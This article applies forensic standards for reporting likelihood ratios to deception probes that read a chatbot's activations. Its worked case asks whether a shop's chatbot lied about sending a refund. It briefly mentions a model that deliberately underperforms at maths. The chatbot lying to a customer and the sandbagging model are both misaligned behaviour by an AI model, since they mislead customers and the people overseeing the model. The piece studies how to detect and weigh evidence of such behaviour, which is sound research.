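If the two probes largely duplicate each other, the fitted weights will be smaller than if their evidence were independent. Researchers in speaker recognition call this way of combining scores fusion. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), a software package for that field, uses the same procedure to combine several systems and to calibrate a single one.

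*Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues, 2026) compared blog posts by 2,287 authors. It used five systems that count features such as punctuation and grammatical particles, and two that rely on language models. The best combination had a Cllr of 0.32. Combining the systems strengthened the likelihood ratios that pointed to the right answer and weakened the misleading ones. Doing the same with deception probes would require a set of confirmed lies that every probe has scored, and the result would hold only for lies of that kind.

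The "refund failed" message and the probe's flag may not be independent either. The chatbot read the message before it replied, so the message affected the activations that the probe measures. It might raise the scores of honest replies as well as dishonest ones. The investigator can avoid assuming independence by measuring the probe's error rates only on replies that followed such a message. If the probe flags 60% of lies and 10% of honest errors in that group, the flag has a likelihood ratio of 6. With a 20% prior that already takes the message into account, the flag raises the probability of a lie to 60%.

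## European rules for reporting a likelihood ratio

An investigator who has a likelihood ratio for the refund reply still has to explain it to whoever will decide the case. Forensic laboratories do this routinely, and several bodies have set rules for it. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) published a guideline in 2015. ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025) includes ISO 21043-4, an international standard on interpreting findings, and the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) gives guidance for England and Wales.

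All these rules are for forensic practitioners, who work with evidence such as DNA, glass and footwear marks. Applying them to probes extends their scope, and an organization that runs a probe for its own inquiry doesn't have to follow them. The closest precedent is one of ENFSI's worked examples, in which software compared the voice in a recorded bomb warning with a suspect's voice. The software's score corresponded to a likelihood ratio of about 210. The expert had checked that the suspect's recording was suitable for the comparison, and the alternative hypothesis was that the speaker was an unknown person "recorded in similar acoustic conditions". The test replies in a probe report need to match the disputed reply in the same way.

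### What the ENFSI guideline requires

ENFSI had more than 60 member laboratories, according to its primer for lawyers (2016). Some already used likelihood ratios. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) notes that the institute had used them in all its departments since 2010. The guideline covers evaluative reports, in which an expert assesses how strongly the findings support one account of events over another.

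ENFSI sets four requirements for such reports. Balance means evaluating the findings under at least two competing propositions, usually one from each side. Logic means reporting how probable the findings are if each proposition is true, never how probable the propositions are. Robustness means the expert can defend the report under cross-examination with sound data or documented experience. Transparency means a reader can trace the reasoning from the findings to the conclusion.

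The logic requirement rules out reporting posterior odds. If the alternative is honest error, an expert following the guideline would report only the likelihood ratio of 14.6 and leave the prior to whoever decides the case.

Where possible, the expert should set the propositions before examining anything. They should change only if the issues or the background information change, or if the findings open a new line of investigation. For most questions about what someone did, the expert should also list the possible findings in advance and assign each a probability under each proposition. A probe with a fixed threshold has only two possible findings. Before running it, the investigator could write down a 73.2% chance of a flag if the chatbot lied and a 5% chance if it made an honest error. Recording these first makes it harder to pick the alternative with the highest ratio after seeing the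 flag. If a flag from a scan started the inquiry, it is too late for this, and ENFSI suggests asking a second expert who has not seen the result to assign the probabilities.

This step can also show that a test isn't worth running. For the model that underperforms at maths, for example, a flag from Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe has a likelihood ratio of only 2.3, and the absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.97. The expert should therefore warn the client beforehand that neither result would help much.

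Without an alternative proposition, the expert can't evaluate the findings. If one side makes no comment, ENFSI lets the expert propose a reasonable alternative on its behalf. Otherwise, the expert can list possible explanations without weighing them, or describe the findings and say that nobody can assess their strength.

ENFSI's example of a shotgun fired at a door shows why proposing an alternative is risky. The suspect made no comment, so the expert assumed he would deny any involvement. Finding gunshot residue on his gloves was 90% likely if he fired the gun and 2% likely if he was not involved, a ratio of 45. Finding more than three characteristic particles was 500 times as likely if he fired the gun (50% against 0.1%). Multiplying the two ratios gave 22,500. But if the suspect later claimed he had stood nearby, or that the gunman had handed him the weapon, the ratio would fall to about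 1.

ENFSI warns that using "he has nothing to do with it" as the alternative hypothesis may maximise the likelihood ratio. The equivalent for a probe is to assume that the alternative to a lie is an ordinary true answer. At the hypothetical rates used earlier, this gives the refund flag a ratio of 73.2, compared with 14.6 if the alternative is honest error and 3.7 if it is role-play.

### Putting the ratio into words

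An ENFSI report can express its conclusion as a number, in words or both, but it must at least indicate the ratio's order of magnitude. The table gives ENFSI's example scale, with the England and Wales scale in the last column.

| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI: support for the first proposition | ENFSI: the findings are... | England and Wales: the observations are... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No help with the issue | No more probable (about 1–3) |
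| 2–10 | Weak | Slightly more probable | Slightly more probable (about 3–10) |
| 10–100 | Moderate | More probable | More probable |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong | Appreciably more probable | Much more probable |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong | Much more probable | Very much more probable |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong | Far more probable | – |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong | Exceedingly more probable | – |

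The running example's ratio of 73.2 counts as moderate support, and so does the ratio of 14.6 when honest error is the alternative. With a 20% prior, the first gives a 95% probability of a lie and the second 79%. A reader told only that support is "moderate" can't tell which alternative the expert used, so the alternative has to appear in the same sentence. If role-play is the alternative, the ratio is 3.7 and the support is weak. The Forensic Science Regulator advises experts to use their judgement when a ratio is near a boundary, including any between about 2 and 4, so an expert in England might decide that a ratio of 3.7 doesn't help at all.

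The two scales also use the same words for different ratios. "Much more probable" means a ratio in the thousands to ENFSI and in the hundreds to the Regulator. ENFSI doesn't always follow its own scale either. In one of its examples, an expert in a burglary case describes glass evidence with a ratio of about 2,000 as "far more probable", which is the scale's term for ratios above 10,000. A report should therefore include the scale it uses.

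### The 2026 guidance for England and Wales

The Regulator's guidance of January 2026 shares ENFSI's four principles. The Regulator describes it as broadly compatible with ISO 21043-4, although some of its recommendations are more specific than the standard and others are absent from it. The ISO standard covers every forensic discipline, and opinions based on statistical models as well as human judgement. Laboratories must document their methods of interpretation and should support them with validation studies.

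The Regulator prefers a calculated, numerical likelihood ratio wherever the data are good enough. How precisely the expert should state it depends on the data behind the probabilities.

| Data behind the probabilities | How to report the ratio | The running example |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiently large, relevant and reliable | A number to two significant figures, or one if it is below 10 | 73 times more probable |
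| Structured but limited, and open to inspection by another expert | An order of magnitude, with words from the scale | Between 10 and 100 times more probable |
| Experience alone, which nobody else can inspect | Words only, with a statement that they rest on experience | More probable |

If the probabilities come from different kinds of data, the least precise kind determines how to report the ratio. An investigator might have a precise estimate of the false positive rate from the shop's own records, but the 73.2% sensitivity comes from role-played lies told by other models, so the refund report belongs in the middle row at best. If the false positive rate for honest errors is only the expert's guess, the report belongs in the bottom row.

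ENFSI lets experts use personal judgement if they can justify it, but they must express it as a probability between 0 and 1, and the report must still indicate the likelihood ratio's order of magnitude. The Regulator, by contrast, worries that a number would suggest more precision than the expert intended. The harder problem for probes is that both approaches assume expertise the examiner may lack. Hardly anyone has relevant experience, because experts learn little from past cases unless they find out which replies were lies. It may therefore be better to decline to give a ratio. ENFSI accepts that an expert who lacks the knowledge to assign one can't evaluate the findings.

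The Regulator also forbids converting a verbal expression of support back into a number. "Moderate support" covers ratios from 10 to 100, which would raise a 20% prior to anywhere from 71% to 96%. If the expert chose the phrase from experience, they may not have assigned a ratio at all.

To guard against the prosecutor's fallacy, the guidance provides a standard passage for experts to include, verbatim or in similar words. In it, the expert states that they have compared how probable the observations would be under each proposition, and that this doesn't mean one proposition is more likely to be true than the other. Which proposition is more likely also depends on the rest of the evidence, some of which the expert may never see.

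### From activations to dishonesty

Forensic scientists distinguish propositions about where a trace came from (source level), what someone did (activity level) and whether it was a crime (offence level). The Regulator also uses a sub-source level, but only for DNA. The mapping below extends these levels to probes. It fits least well at the source level, because activations are not a trace that someone left behind.

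| Level | Forensic example | Refund reply | What the expert can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Did the blood come from the suspect? | Do the activations resemble those from known lies or those from known honest statements? | Report a ratio |
| Activity | Did the suspect strike the victim? | Did the chatbot assert that the refund had gone out while believing that it had not? | Report a ratio, if there are enough data and background information |
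| Offence | Was it an assault? | Was there dishonesty in law? | Leave it to the court |

One of ENFSI's examples shows how much the source level and the activity level can differ. Police saw someone throw a bag of heroin from a car, and DNA on the bag matched one of the three occupants. The occupants said any match arose because the officer who arrested them had carried the DNA to the bag. The expert put the chance of finding such DNA at 30% if the man had handled the bag. For the innocent explanation, the expert multiplied four probabilities: that the man's DNA got onto the officer's hand (50%), that it passed from there to the outside of a glove (20%), that it passed from the glove to the bag (1%), and that the person who really handled the bag left no usable DNA (70%).

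0.3 / (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.7) ≈ 430

The report gave this as about 400. A ratio for whether the DNA came from this man or a stranger would probably have been far higher, but nobody was asking that question.

The probe's ratio of 73.2 has a similar weakness. It compares role-played lies with everyday answers, so it mainly shows which of those two groups the activations more closely resemble. The shop accepts that the probe flagged the reply but disputes why.

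According to ENFSI, a lack of data about an activity doesn't justify switching to a source-level question, since readers could mistake a large source-level ratio for strong evidence of the activity. An expert with no data on honest errors therefore shouldn't report the 73.2 just because it comes from measurements. An expert who does report at the source level must state that the result doesn't address the alleged activity. The Forensic Science Regulator also accepts a lower-level answer if the expert explains why a higher-level one was impossible.

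At the offence level, the Regulator leaves the ultimate question of criminal liability to the court, and names dishonesty as an element beyond science. A doctor can describe a wound without deciding whether it was a "wounding" in law. A probe expert can help to establish whether the chatbot believed its reply, but not whether anyone acted dishonestly. That question presumably concerns the shop or the people who wrote the chatbot's instructions, and activations contain no evidence of what those people intended.

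### Why "the probe shows the model lied" fails

A categorical opinion states outright that one proposition is true. The ENFSI guideline does not cover such opinions, though it notes that a likelihood ratio still measures the strength of the evidence behind them. ISO 21043-4, as quoted in *The Trojan Horse of ‘Impossibility’* (Kotsoglou and Biedermann, 2026), allows them only when the expert judges that the observations would be impossible if any alternative were true. The denominator of the likelihood ratio is then zero and the ratio is infinite.

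A probe's flag can't meet that condition because honest answers are known to trigger it. A stricter threshold wouldn't fix this, since no finite test can establish a false positive rate of zero.

The Regulator's wording is looser in places. Its glossary also uses the word "impossible", but only about the alternatives that the expert considered, and elsewhere the test is whether any plausible alternative remains. The guidance's example is an unknown substance that reacts as expected to several independent tests, when no other known substance would. A flag on the refund reply fails this test too, because the shop's own explanation, honest error, is plausible and nobody has ruled out that the probe also flags honest errors.

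The Regulator also confines categorical opinions to source and sub-source questions, except that an expert may occasionally rule out an activity. Whether the chatbot lied is an activity-level question, so an expert can't say categorically that it did. The exception doesn't help the shop, because a probe that misses 26.8% of lies can't rule out a lie when it doesn't flag a reply.

Kotsoglou and Biedermann argue that even the ISO condition allows too much. An expert who matches a bullet to one gun "to the exclusion of all others" has compared it with only a few guns, or perhaps just one. The expert has ruled out those few alternatives by examining them, and the rest by assuming that they couldn't have left the same marks. Kotsoglou and Biedermann accept that one could read the ISO condition strictly enough to rule out nearly all categorical opinions. But the condition depends on the expert's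 own judgement of what is impossible, and they note that *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) describes such judgement as vulnerable to bias.

Their objection is even stronger for probes. The number of guns in the world is finite, but nobody has a complete list of the things other than lying that raise a probe's score. An investigator can read the chatbot's instructions and rule out role-play, but a quirk of wording or topic that nobody has thought to test could still raise the score.

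ISO 21043-4 also forbids experts to present a categorical opinion as a fact, as they would by writing "shows". The expert can state as fact that the probe's score was above the threshold. The Regulator makes the same distinction between "I found none of the material" and "None of the material was present". If the chatbot's log contained a written plan to mislead the customer, the investigator might reasonably conclude that the chatbot lied, but that conclusion would be based mainly on the log.

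### A specimen report

A report on the refund reply needs a false positive rate for honest errors. Suppose the shop's records contain 59 independent cases in which the same chatbot, under the same instructions, made an honest mistake about a payment, and the probe flags none of them. As calculated earlier, this result supports a likelihood ratio of at least 15 if the sensitivity of 73.2% holds. The empirical upper bound is about 44, so an order of magnitude of 10 to 100 is reasonable.

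> **Evaluative report on a chatbot's reply about a refund.** The issue is whether the chatbot lied when it told a customer that the shop had sent a refund on Monday. Payment records show that the shop had sent nothing, and the shop attributes the reply to an honest error. The examiner compared two propositions: the chatbot believed that the refund had not gone out (a lie), or it mistakenly believed that the refund had gone out (an honest error). The examiner fixed these propositions and the probe's threshold before scoring the reply, which the probe flagged. A probe of the same design caught 73.2% of role-played lies in tests on other models, and the probe in this case flagged none of 59 honest errors about payments by this chatbot. Another expert can inspect the replies and scores. In the examiner's opinion, a flag is between 10 and 100 times more probable if the chatbot lied than if it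 made an honest error. On the attached verbal scale, the flag provides moderate support for a lie rather than an honest error. This does not establish that a lie is more likely, which depends on all the evidence in the case. Nobody has measured how often the probe catches lies that this chatbot tells without instruction, and if it catches fewer than half of them, the likelihood ratio could be below 10. The examiner has not considered role-play, guessing, or whether anyone acted dishonestly in law. Other experts could hold a broad range of opinions. The examiner will need to evaluate the flag again if the shop gives a different explanation or new information emerges about the chatbot's instructions.

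The entry on the range of opinion comes from guidance in which the Regulator asks experts to assess how far others might disagree. The Regulator expects a broad range when there is little relevant published data and the assumptions are controversial, and both are true of probes.

The next table takes a faulty report on the same flag, sentence by sentence.

| Faulty report | Error | Specimen report |
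|---|---|---|
| "The probe is 99% accurate." | Doesn't identify the error rate or the kind of statement it applies to | Gives the sensitivity and the test on honest errors separately |
| "The activations are consistent with lying." | Considers only one proposition; they may be just as consistent with an honest error | Compares a lie with an honest error |
| "The likelihood ratio is 73.2." | Leaves out the alternative, and is more precise than the data allow | Between 10 and 100, against an honest error |
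| "There is only a 1% chance that the reply was honest." | Prosecutor's fallacy | Gives the probability of a flag, not of a lie |
| "The probe shows that the model lied." | Categorical opinion about an activity, presented as fact, when honest statements can also cause flags | Moderate support, presented as an opinion |
| "The customer was the victim of dishonesty." | Offence-level conclusion, which belongs to the court | Leaves dishonesty open |
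| "No further analysis is necessary." | Ignores the possibility of new information or a different explanation | States what would require a new evaluation |

A careful reader could find most of these errors in the report, but others show up only in the case file. Auditors using ENFSI's checklist check whether the propositions in the conclusion are the ones the expert set at the outset, and whether the file contains the assigned probabilities and the data behind them. The investigator should therefore keep a dated record of the propositions and threshold, along with the model version, the chatbot's instructions and the scores of all 59 test replies.

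## How courts and jurors receive likelihood ratios

According to the specimen report, a flag is between 10 and 100 times more probable if the chatbot lied than if it made an honest error. In experiments, most people given a ratio like this change their minds much less than Bayes' rule requires, and some change them in the wrong direction.

### How far a ratio moves people

Researchers usually ask participants how likely a suspect is to be guilty, or to be the source of a trace, then give them an expert's likelihood ratio and ask again. Dividing the second odds by the first gives the **effective likelihood ratio**. A participant who moves from 20% to 50% has gone from odds of 1:4 to 1:1, so their effective ratio is 4, even if the expert gave a different number.

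Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, reviewed 17 papers that tested numerical ratios on participants. Several of the reviewers had run some of the experiments. With one possible exception, average effective ratios were always closer to 1 than the ratios the experts gave, and usually much closer. The median effective ratio was often below ten when the expert gave a ratio of one million, and in a study by Bali and colleagues it was also below ten for a ratio of 100. An investigator who starts with a 20% probability should reach 96% on a ratio of 100, but would reach only 71% on an effective ratio of ten.

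Some of this caution may be reasonable. A juror who thinks a laboratory would wrongly report a match for one innocent person in ten should not use a ratio above about ten, however rare the matching feature is. In one experiment, participants gave the same ratio more weight when it came from DNA than from a shoe mark. In another, those who thought better of the expert's testimony gave the ratio more weight. In seven of the papers, researchers gave participants a ratio for the source of a trace but asked them about guilt. A juror can accept that a suspect left a mark without concluding that he committed the crime.

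People respond more strongly to higher likelihood ratios, but they may not distinguish finely between them. In one experiment, ratios of 5 and 55 produced about the same average belief, while 550, 5,500 and 550,000 all produced about the same higher one. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may sort ratios into low and high, with the boundary between 100 and 450, though nobody has tested this directly. If they are right, readers would respond in much the same way to a flag's ratios of 73.2 against a true statement, 14.6 against an honest error and 3.7 against role-play.

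### Weak support for guilt read as innocence

When an expert puts a low likelihood ratio into words, jurors can take evidence of guilt as evidence of innocence, even though verbal scales are meant to help people who struggle with numbers. Perkins's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* describes an experiment by the psychologist Kristy Martire in which mock jurors read a report on a shoe mark. They thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty than before when the report gave a ratio of 4.5, but more than half thought guilt less likely when it called the same evidence "weak or limited" support.

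Martire and colleagues later compared four ways of presenting such evidence. The table gives the share of participants who read weak support for guilt as support for innocence.

| Presentation | Share who moved the wrong way |
|---|---|
| Words alone | 64% |
| A mark on an unnumbered line | 38% |
| Words, with the whole verbal scale | 32% |
| Number | 13% |

Showing readers the whole scale halved the error, presumably because they could see that "weak" evidence still pointed towards guilt. Giving them the number reduced the error further. Some of the 13% who still made it may not have been paying attention, a common problem in online studies.

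If the alternative to a lie is role-play, the refund flag is only weak support for a lie on ENFSI's scale, and a report that gave only the words "weak support" could persuade many readers that the chatbot was honest. The England and Wales scale's wording, "slightly more probable if", might avoid this because it has the form of a ratio. The 17 papers tested only statements about how strongly the evidence supports a proposition, not wording in the form of a ratio.

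### The prosecutor's fallacy after an explanation

Explaining what a likelihood ratio means might help prevent the prosecutor's fallacy. William Thompson, who helped name the fallacy in 1987, tested this with colleagues in 2025. Participants watched a video of an expert testifying that the evidence had a likelihood ratio of either 30 or 3,000. Some also heard an explanation of likelihood ratios. The researchers varied the case so that some participants would have higher prior odds than others.

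Morrison and colleagues report the results without participants who started at even odds, because the fallacy and the correct calculation give the same answer in their case.

| | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 232 | 272 |
| Took the ratio as the posterior odds | 31 (13%) | 47 (17%) |
| Updated as Bayes' rule requires | 7 (3.0%) | 2 (0.7%) |

The difference of four percentage points in the fallacy rate could easily be due to chance. The 95% range runs from a reduction of about ten points to an increase of about two. An explanation may help somewhat, but most people who would commit the fallacy without one would still commit it.

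People accept the fallacy far more often when someone else states it. In the study by Bali and colleagues, 93% of participants who had seen numerical ratios failed to spot the error in a written statement. In an older experiment using excerpts from real trials, even criminal-justice professionals accepted fallacious statements 15% of the time, and students of forensic medicine did so 69% of the time. Morrison and colleagues suspect that the highest figures come from participants who skimmed the statements and agreed with familiar wording. Jurors might treat a lawyer's closing speech the same way, so the higher rates may be the better guide when one side has an interest in misstating the ratio.

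The review concludes that existing research does not settle how experts should present likelihood ratios. Numbers prevented the weak-evidence error better than words did. Words sometimes seemed better at preventing the prosecutor's fallacy, possibly because the fallacious statements resembled the numerical testimony. No format reliably led people to the right posterior odds. A probe's ratios are often below 10, so the weak-evidence error is the better documented danger for probe evidence. This favours giving a number where the data allow one.

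### Whose ratio is it?

Even a reader who understood the ratio perfectly might have no reason to adopt it. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017), Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argued that Bayes' rule tells one person how to update their own beliefs. Forensic experts instead propose a mixture:

juror's posterior odds = juror's prior odds × expert's likelihood ratio

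Bayesian theory does not require jurors to use an expert's likelihood ratio, because that ratio depends on the expert's choice of data and statistical model. Lund and Iyer wanted experts to show how much the ratio changes under other reasonable assumptions.

The refund flag's likelihood ratio of at least 15 depends on the probe catching 73.2% of this chatbot's lies. If the probe catches only 40%, the median that Hollinsworth and colleagues found for trained lies, the ratio could be as low as 8, which would be weak rather than moderate support on ENFSI's scale.

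Simone Gittelson and colleagues replied in 2018 that experts offer the court a ratio, which it is free to reject or give less weight. Franco Taroni and colleagues had already made a more technical objection to putting a range on a ratio. In their view, a probability already expresses all of the expert's uncertainty, so a range has nothing left to describe. An expert who thinks the probe's false positive rate is equally likely to be 2% or 8% should assign a 5% probability to the probe flagging an honest error. This gives a single ratio of 14.6, rather than a range from 9 (at 8%) to 37 (at 2%).

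Taroni's argument holds for the expert's own beliefs, but a judge may have good reason to think a figure of 8% is more likely than 2%. If the report gives only the likelihood ratio of 14.6, that judge can't work out a different answer. The expert can satisfy both sides by giving one ratio and listing the assumptions that would change it most.

### The presumption of innocence

Some lawyers object on principle to likelihood ratios in criminal trials. Sallavaci's *Algorithms on Trial* sets out their case, which arose from software that interprets mixed DNA samples. A ratio compares the prosecution's account with a defence account that the laboratory proposed. The critics say it therefore appears to answer the jury's own question and undermines the rule that the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

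Sallavaci argues that this criticism misunderstands both the expert's task and the scope of the presumption of innocence. The expert's ratio can be combined with any prior, however low. A jury that starts with odds of guilt of 1 to a million and hears a ratio of 1,000 should still think the defendant is very probably innocent.

The critics have a stronger case against how jurors use likelihood ratios. Jurors who commit the prosecutor's fallacy implicitly assume even prior odds, which is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. In the 2025 experiment by Thompson and colleagues, a substantial share of participants explicitly gave even prior odds, though the first question may have encouraged this by offering "equally likely" as an answer. The laboratory's choice of a defence account is also a problem when the defendant has said nothing, as in ENFSI's shotgun example.

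The presumption of innocence protects people charged with crimes. It would matter if prosecutors charged someone at the shop with fraud and used the flag as evidence, but it does not apply to the chatbot or to an ordinary civil claim for the refund.

### *R v T* and thin data

The best-known judicial criticism of likelihood ratios is *R v T* (2010), in which the Court of Appeal of England and Wales quashed a murder conviction based partly on a shoe mark. The prosecution's expert had assigned likelihood ratios of 5 to the sole pattern, 10 to the size and 2 to the wear, and multiplied them to get 100. The jury heard only that there was "moderate" scientific support for the view that the defendant's shoes made the mark.

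The court objected that the expert had not disclosed the calculation and that the data on shoes were too uncertain. The expert had used a laboratory database, but national sales figures would have given a much higher ratio. The court ruled that experts should not use likelihood ratios or Bayes' theorem outside DNA and possibly other fields with a firm statistical base.

Forensic statisticians protested at once, including in a position statement with 31 authors and supporters. They argued that the court had confused the likelihood ratio with Bayes' theorem, which the expert did not need to apply. They also argued that an expert must compare two propositions even when the data are poor. An expert who says only that a shoe "could have made" a mark must still have some idea of how many other shoes could have made it, and a court cannot examine that idea unless the expert states it.

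The statisticians were right about the logic, but the court had reason to distrust numbers based on little data. Morrison and colleagues cite a study in which handwriting examiners estimated how common certain features were, with an average error of 20 percentage points. If a probe examiner guesses that the probe flags 5% of honest errors and the true rate is 25%, the likelihood ratio is 2.9 instead of 14.6. The current guidance for England and Wales partly meets both concerns, since it keeps the comparison of propositions but lets examiners state the result only in words when their opinion rests on experience alone. Probe examiners can often collect more data by running the model again and recording more honest errors, an option shoe examiners mostly lack.

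### Four ways to report a flag

An examiner could give a court something other than a likelihood ratio. The table shows four possible reports on the refund flag, using the hypothetical false positive rate of 5% for honest errors.

| Format | Example | What a reader can do wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical verdict | "The chatbot lied." | Adopt the examiner's hidden prior, then count the payment record again |
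| Error rates | "The probe flags 73.2% of lies and 5% of honest errors." | Conclude that a lie is 95% certain, or ignore one of the rates |
| Likelihood ratio | "A flag is 14.6 times as probable if the chatbot lied as if it made an honest error." | Read 14.6 as the odds of a lie, or barely change their mind |
| Chart of posterior against prior | "If you thought a lie 1% likely, the flag makes it 13%. If you thought it 20% likely, the flag makes it 79%." | Choose the row that gives the answer they want, or count the same evidence twice |

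The verdict is the worst of these, because a reader who disagrees with the examiner's starting point cannot remove it from the conclusion.

In its influential report *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) recommended that examiners who report a match also report their method's error rate, meaning how often it produces false matches in realistic tests. To avoid overstating the evidence, PCAST recommended using the upper end of the confidence interval. For fingerprints, it found that the false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. A court that heard both figures would know how much the error rate depends on the choice of study, which it might not learn from a single likelihood ratio.

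Readers given error rates must still combine two numbers and avoid the prosecutor's fallacy. Error rates also depend on a threshold. Morrison and colleagues criticise PCAST's approach to continuous measurements for its "cliff-edge effect", in which a tiny difference in score turns a non-match into a match. A probe's flag has the same defect, because a tiny difference in score can determine whether the probe raises it.

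A chart does the multiplication for the reader, but the few tests of charts are not encouraging. In a 2002 experiment by Dale Nance and Scott Morris, 9% of participants who received a ratio of 25 and a chart gave the answer that the prosecutor's fallacy produces, compared with 8% of those who received the ratio alone. Some charts in these studies also listed prior probabilities in steps of five percentage points, with no row between 0% and 5%. For a flag with a ratio of 14.6, the 5% row gives a 43% probability of a lie. If the flag came from a scan of traffic in which one statement in 1,000 is a lie, the correct probability is 1.4%.

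For the refund reply, the most defensible choice is to give a numerical likelihood ratio or range, name the alternative hypothesis in the same sentence, and include the two error rates behind the ratio and a short chart that shows the base rate for scanned traffic. Nobody has tested that combination, but it lets a careful reader check each step.

### Proposed Rule 707

A US court would first have to decide whether to admit the probe's output. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert who relies on an AI tool must show that the method is reliable. Judges commonly apply the factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) lists these factors, which include the method's known or potential error rate.

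A party might try to avoid that scrutiny by having an employee with no expertise run the probe and read out the result. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same reliability requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The federal judiciary published a first version in August 2025, and it drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026).

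The rule has since stalled. In May 2026 the advisory committee revised the text but decided to consult technology experts before going further (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). The committee above it sent the rule back for more study in June (Proskauer, *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

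The revised text requires reliable methods, reliably applied, and ordinarily an expert to explain them. It does not mention error rates, but the draft committee note does. The note would guide judges without binding them. Under the note, a party could in exceptional cases do without an expert if it produced convincing validation tests and studies that show "a low rate of error". The court should usually find a system unreliable if nobody can explain how it reaches its results, but an expert could overcome this by describing the system's training and showing a low error rate.

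The note gives no figure for "low" and does not specify which error it means. A probe with a 1% false positive rate might seem to qualify, even though most of its flags are wrong when lies are rare. In the refund case, judges would get more use from the note's question about whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case at hand. Tests on role-played lies and everyday answers would probably not be similar enough.

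Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Courts generally bar witnesses from repeating what another person told them, and Bellin would extend this hearsay rule to statements by AI. Furman reports that the committee thought the existing rule unlikely to apply to them, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a machine.

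People disagree about how urgent the problem is. The American Civil Liberties Union told the committee that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. A witness in the U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) searched the case law up to January 2026 and found no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. Neither discussed probes, and the examples in Furman's report are facial recognition and a program that compares works of art.

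US courts have much more experience with lie detectors for people than with probes, and they have been wary of them. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the court excluded a forerunner of the polygraph that relied on blood pressure, and made general acceptance among scientists the test for new methods. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials, noting that scientists disagreed about the test's reliability. Four of the justices added that judging whether a witness is lying is the jury's job. The concern about reliability applies to probes at least as much as it did to the polygraph. The argument about the jury's role applies less well to a chatbot, since jurors cannot watch its face or hear its voice as it answers.
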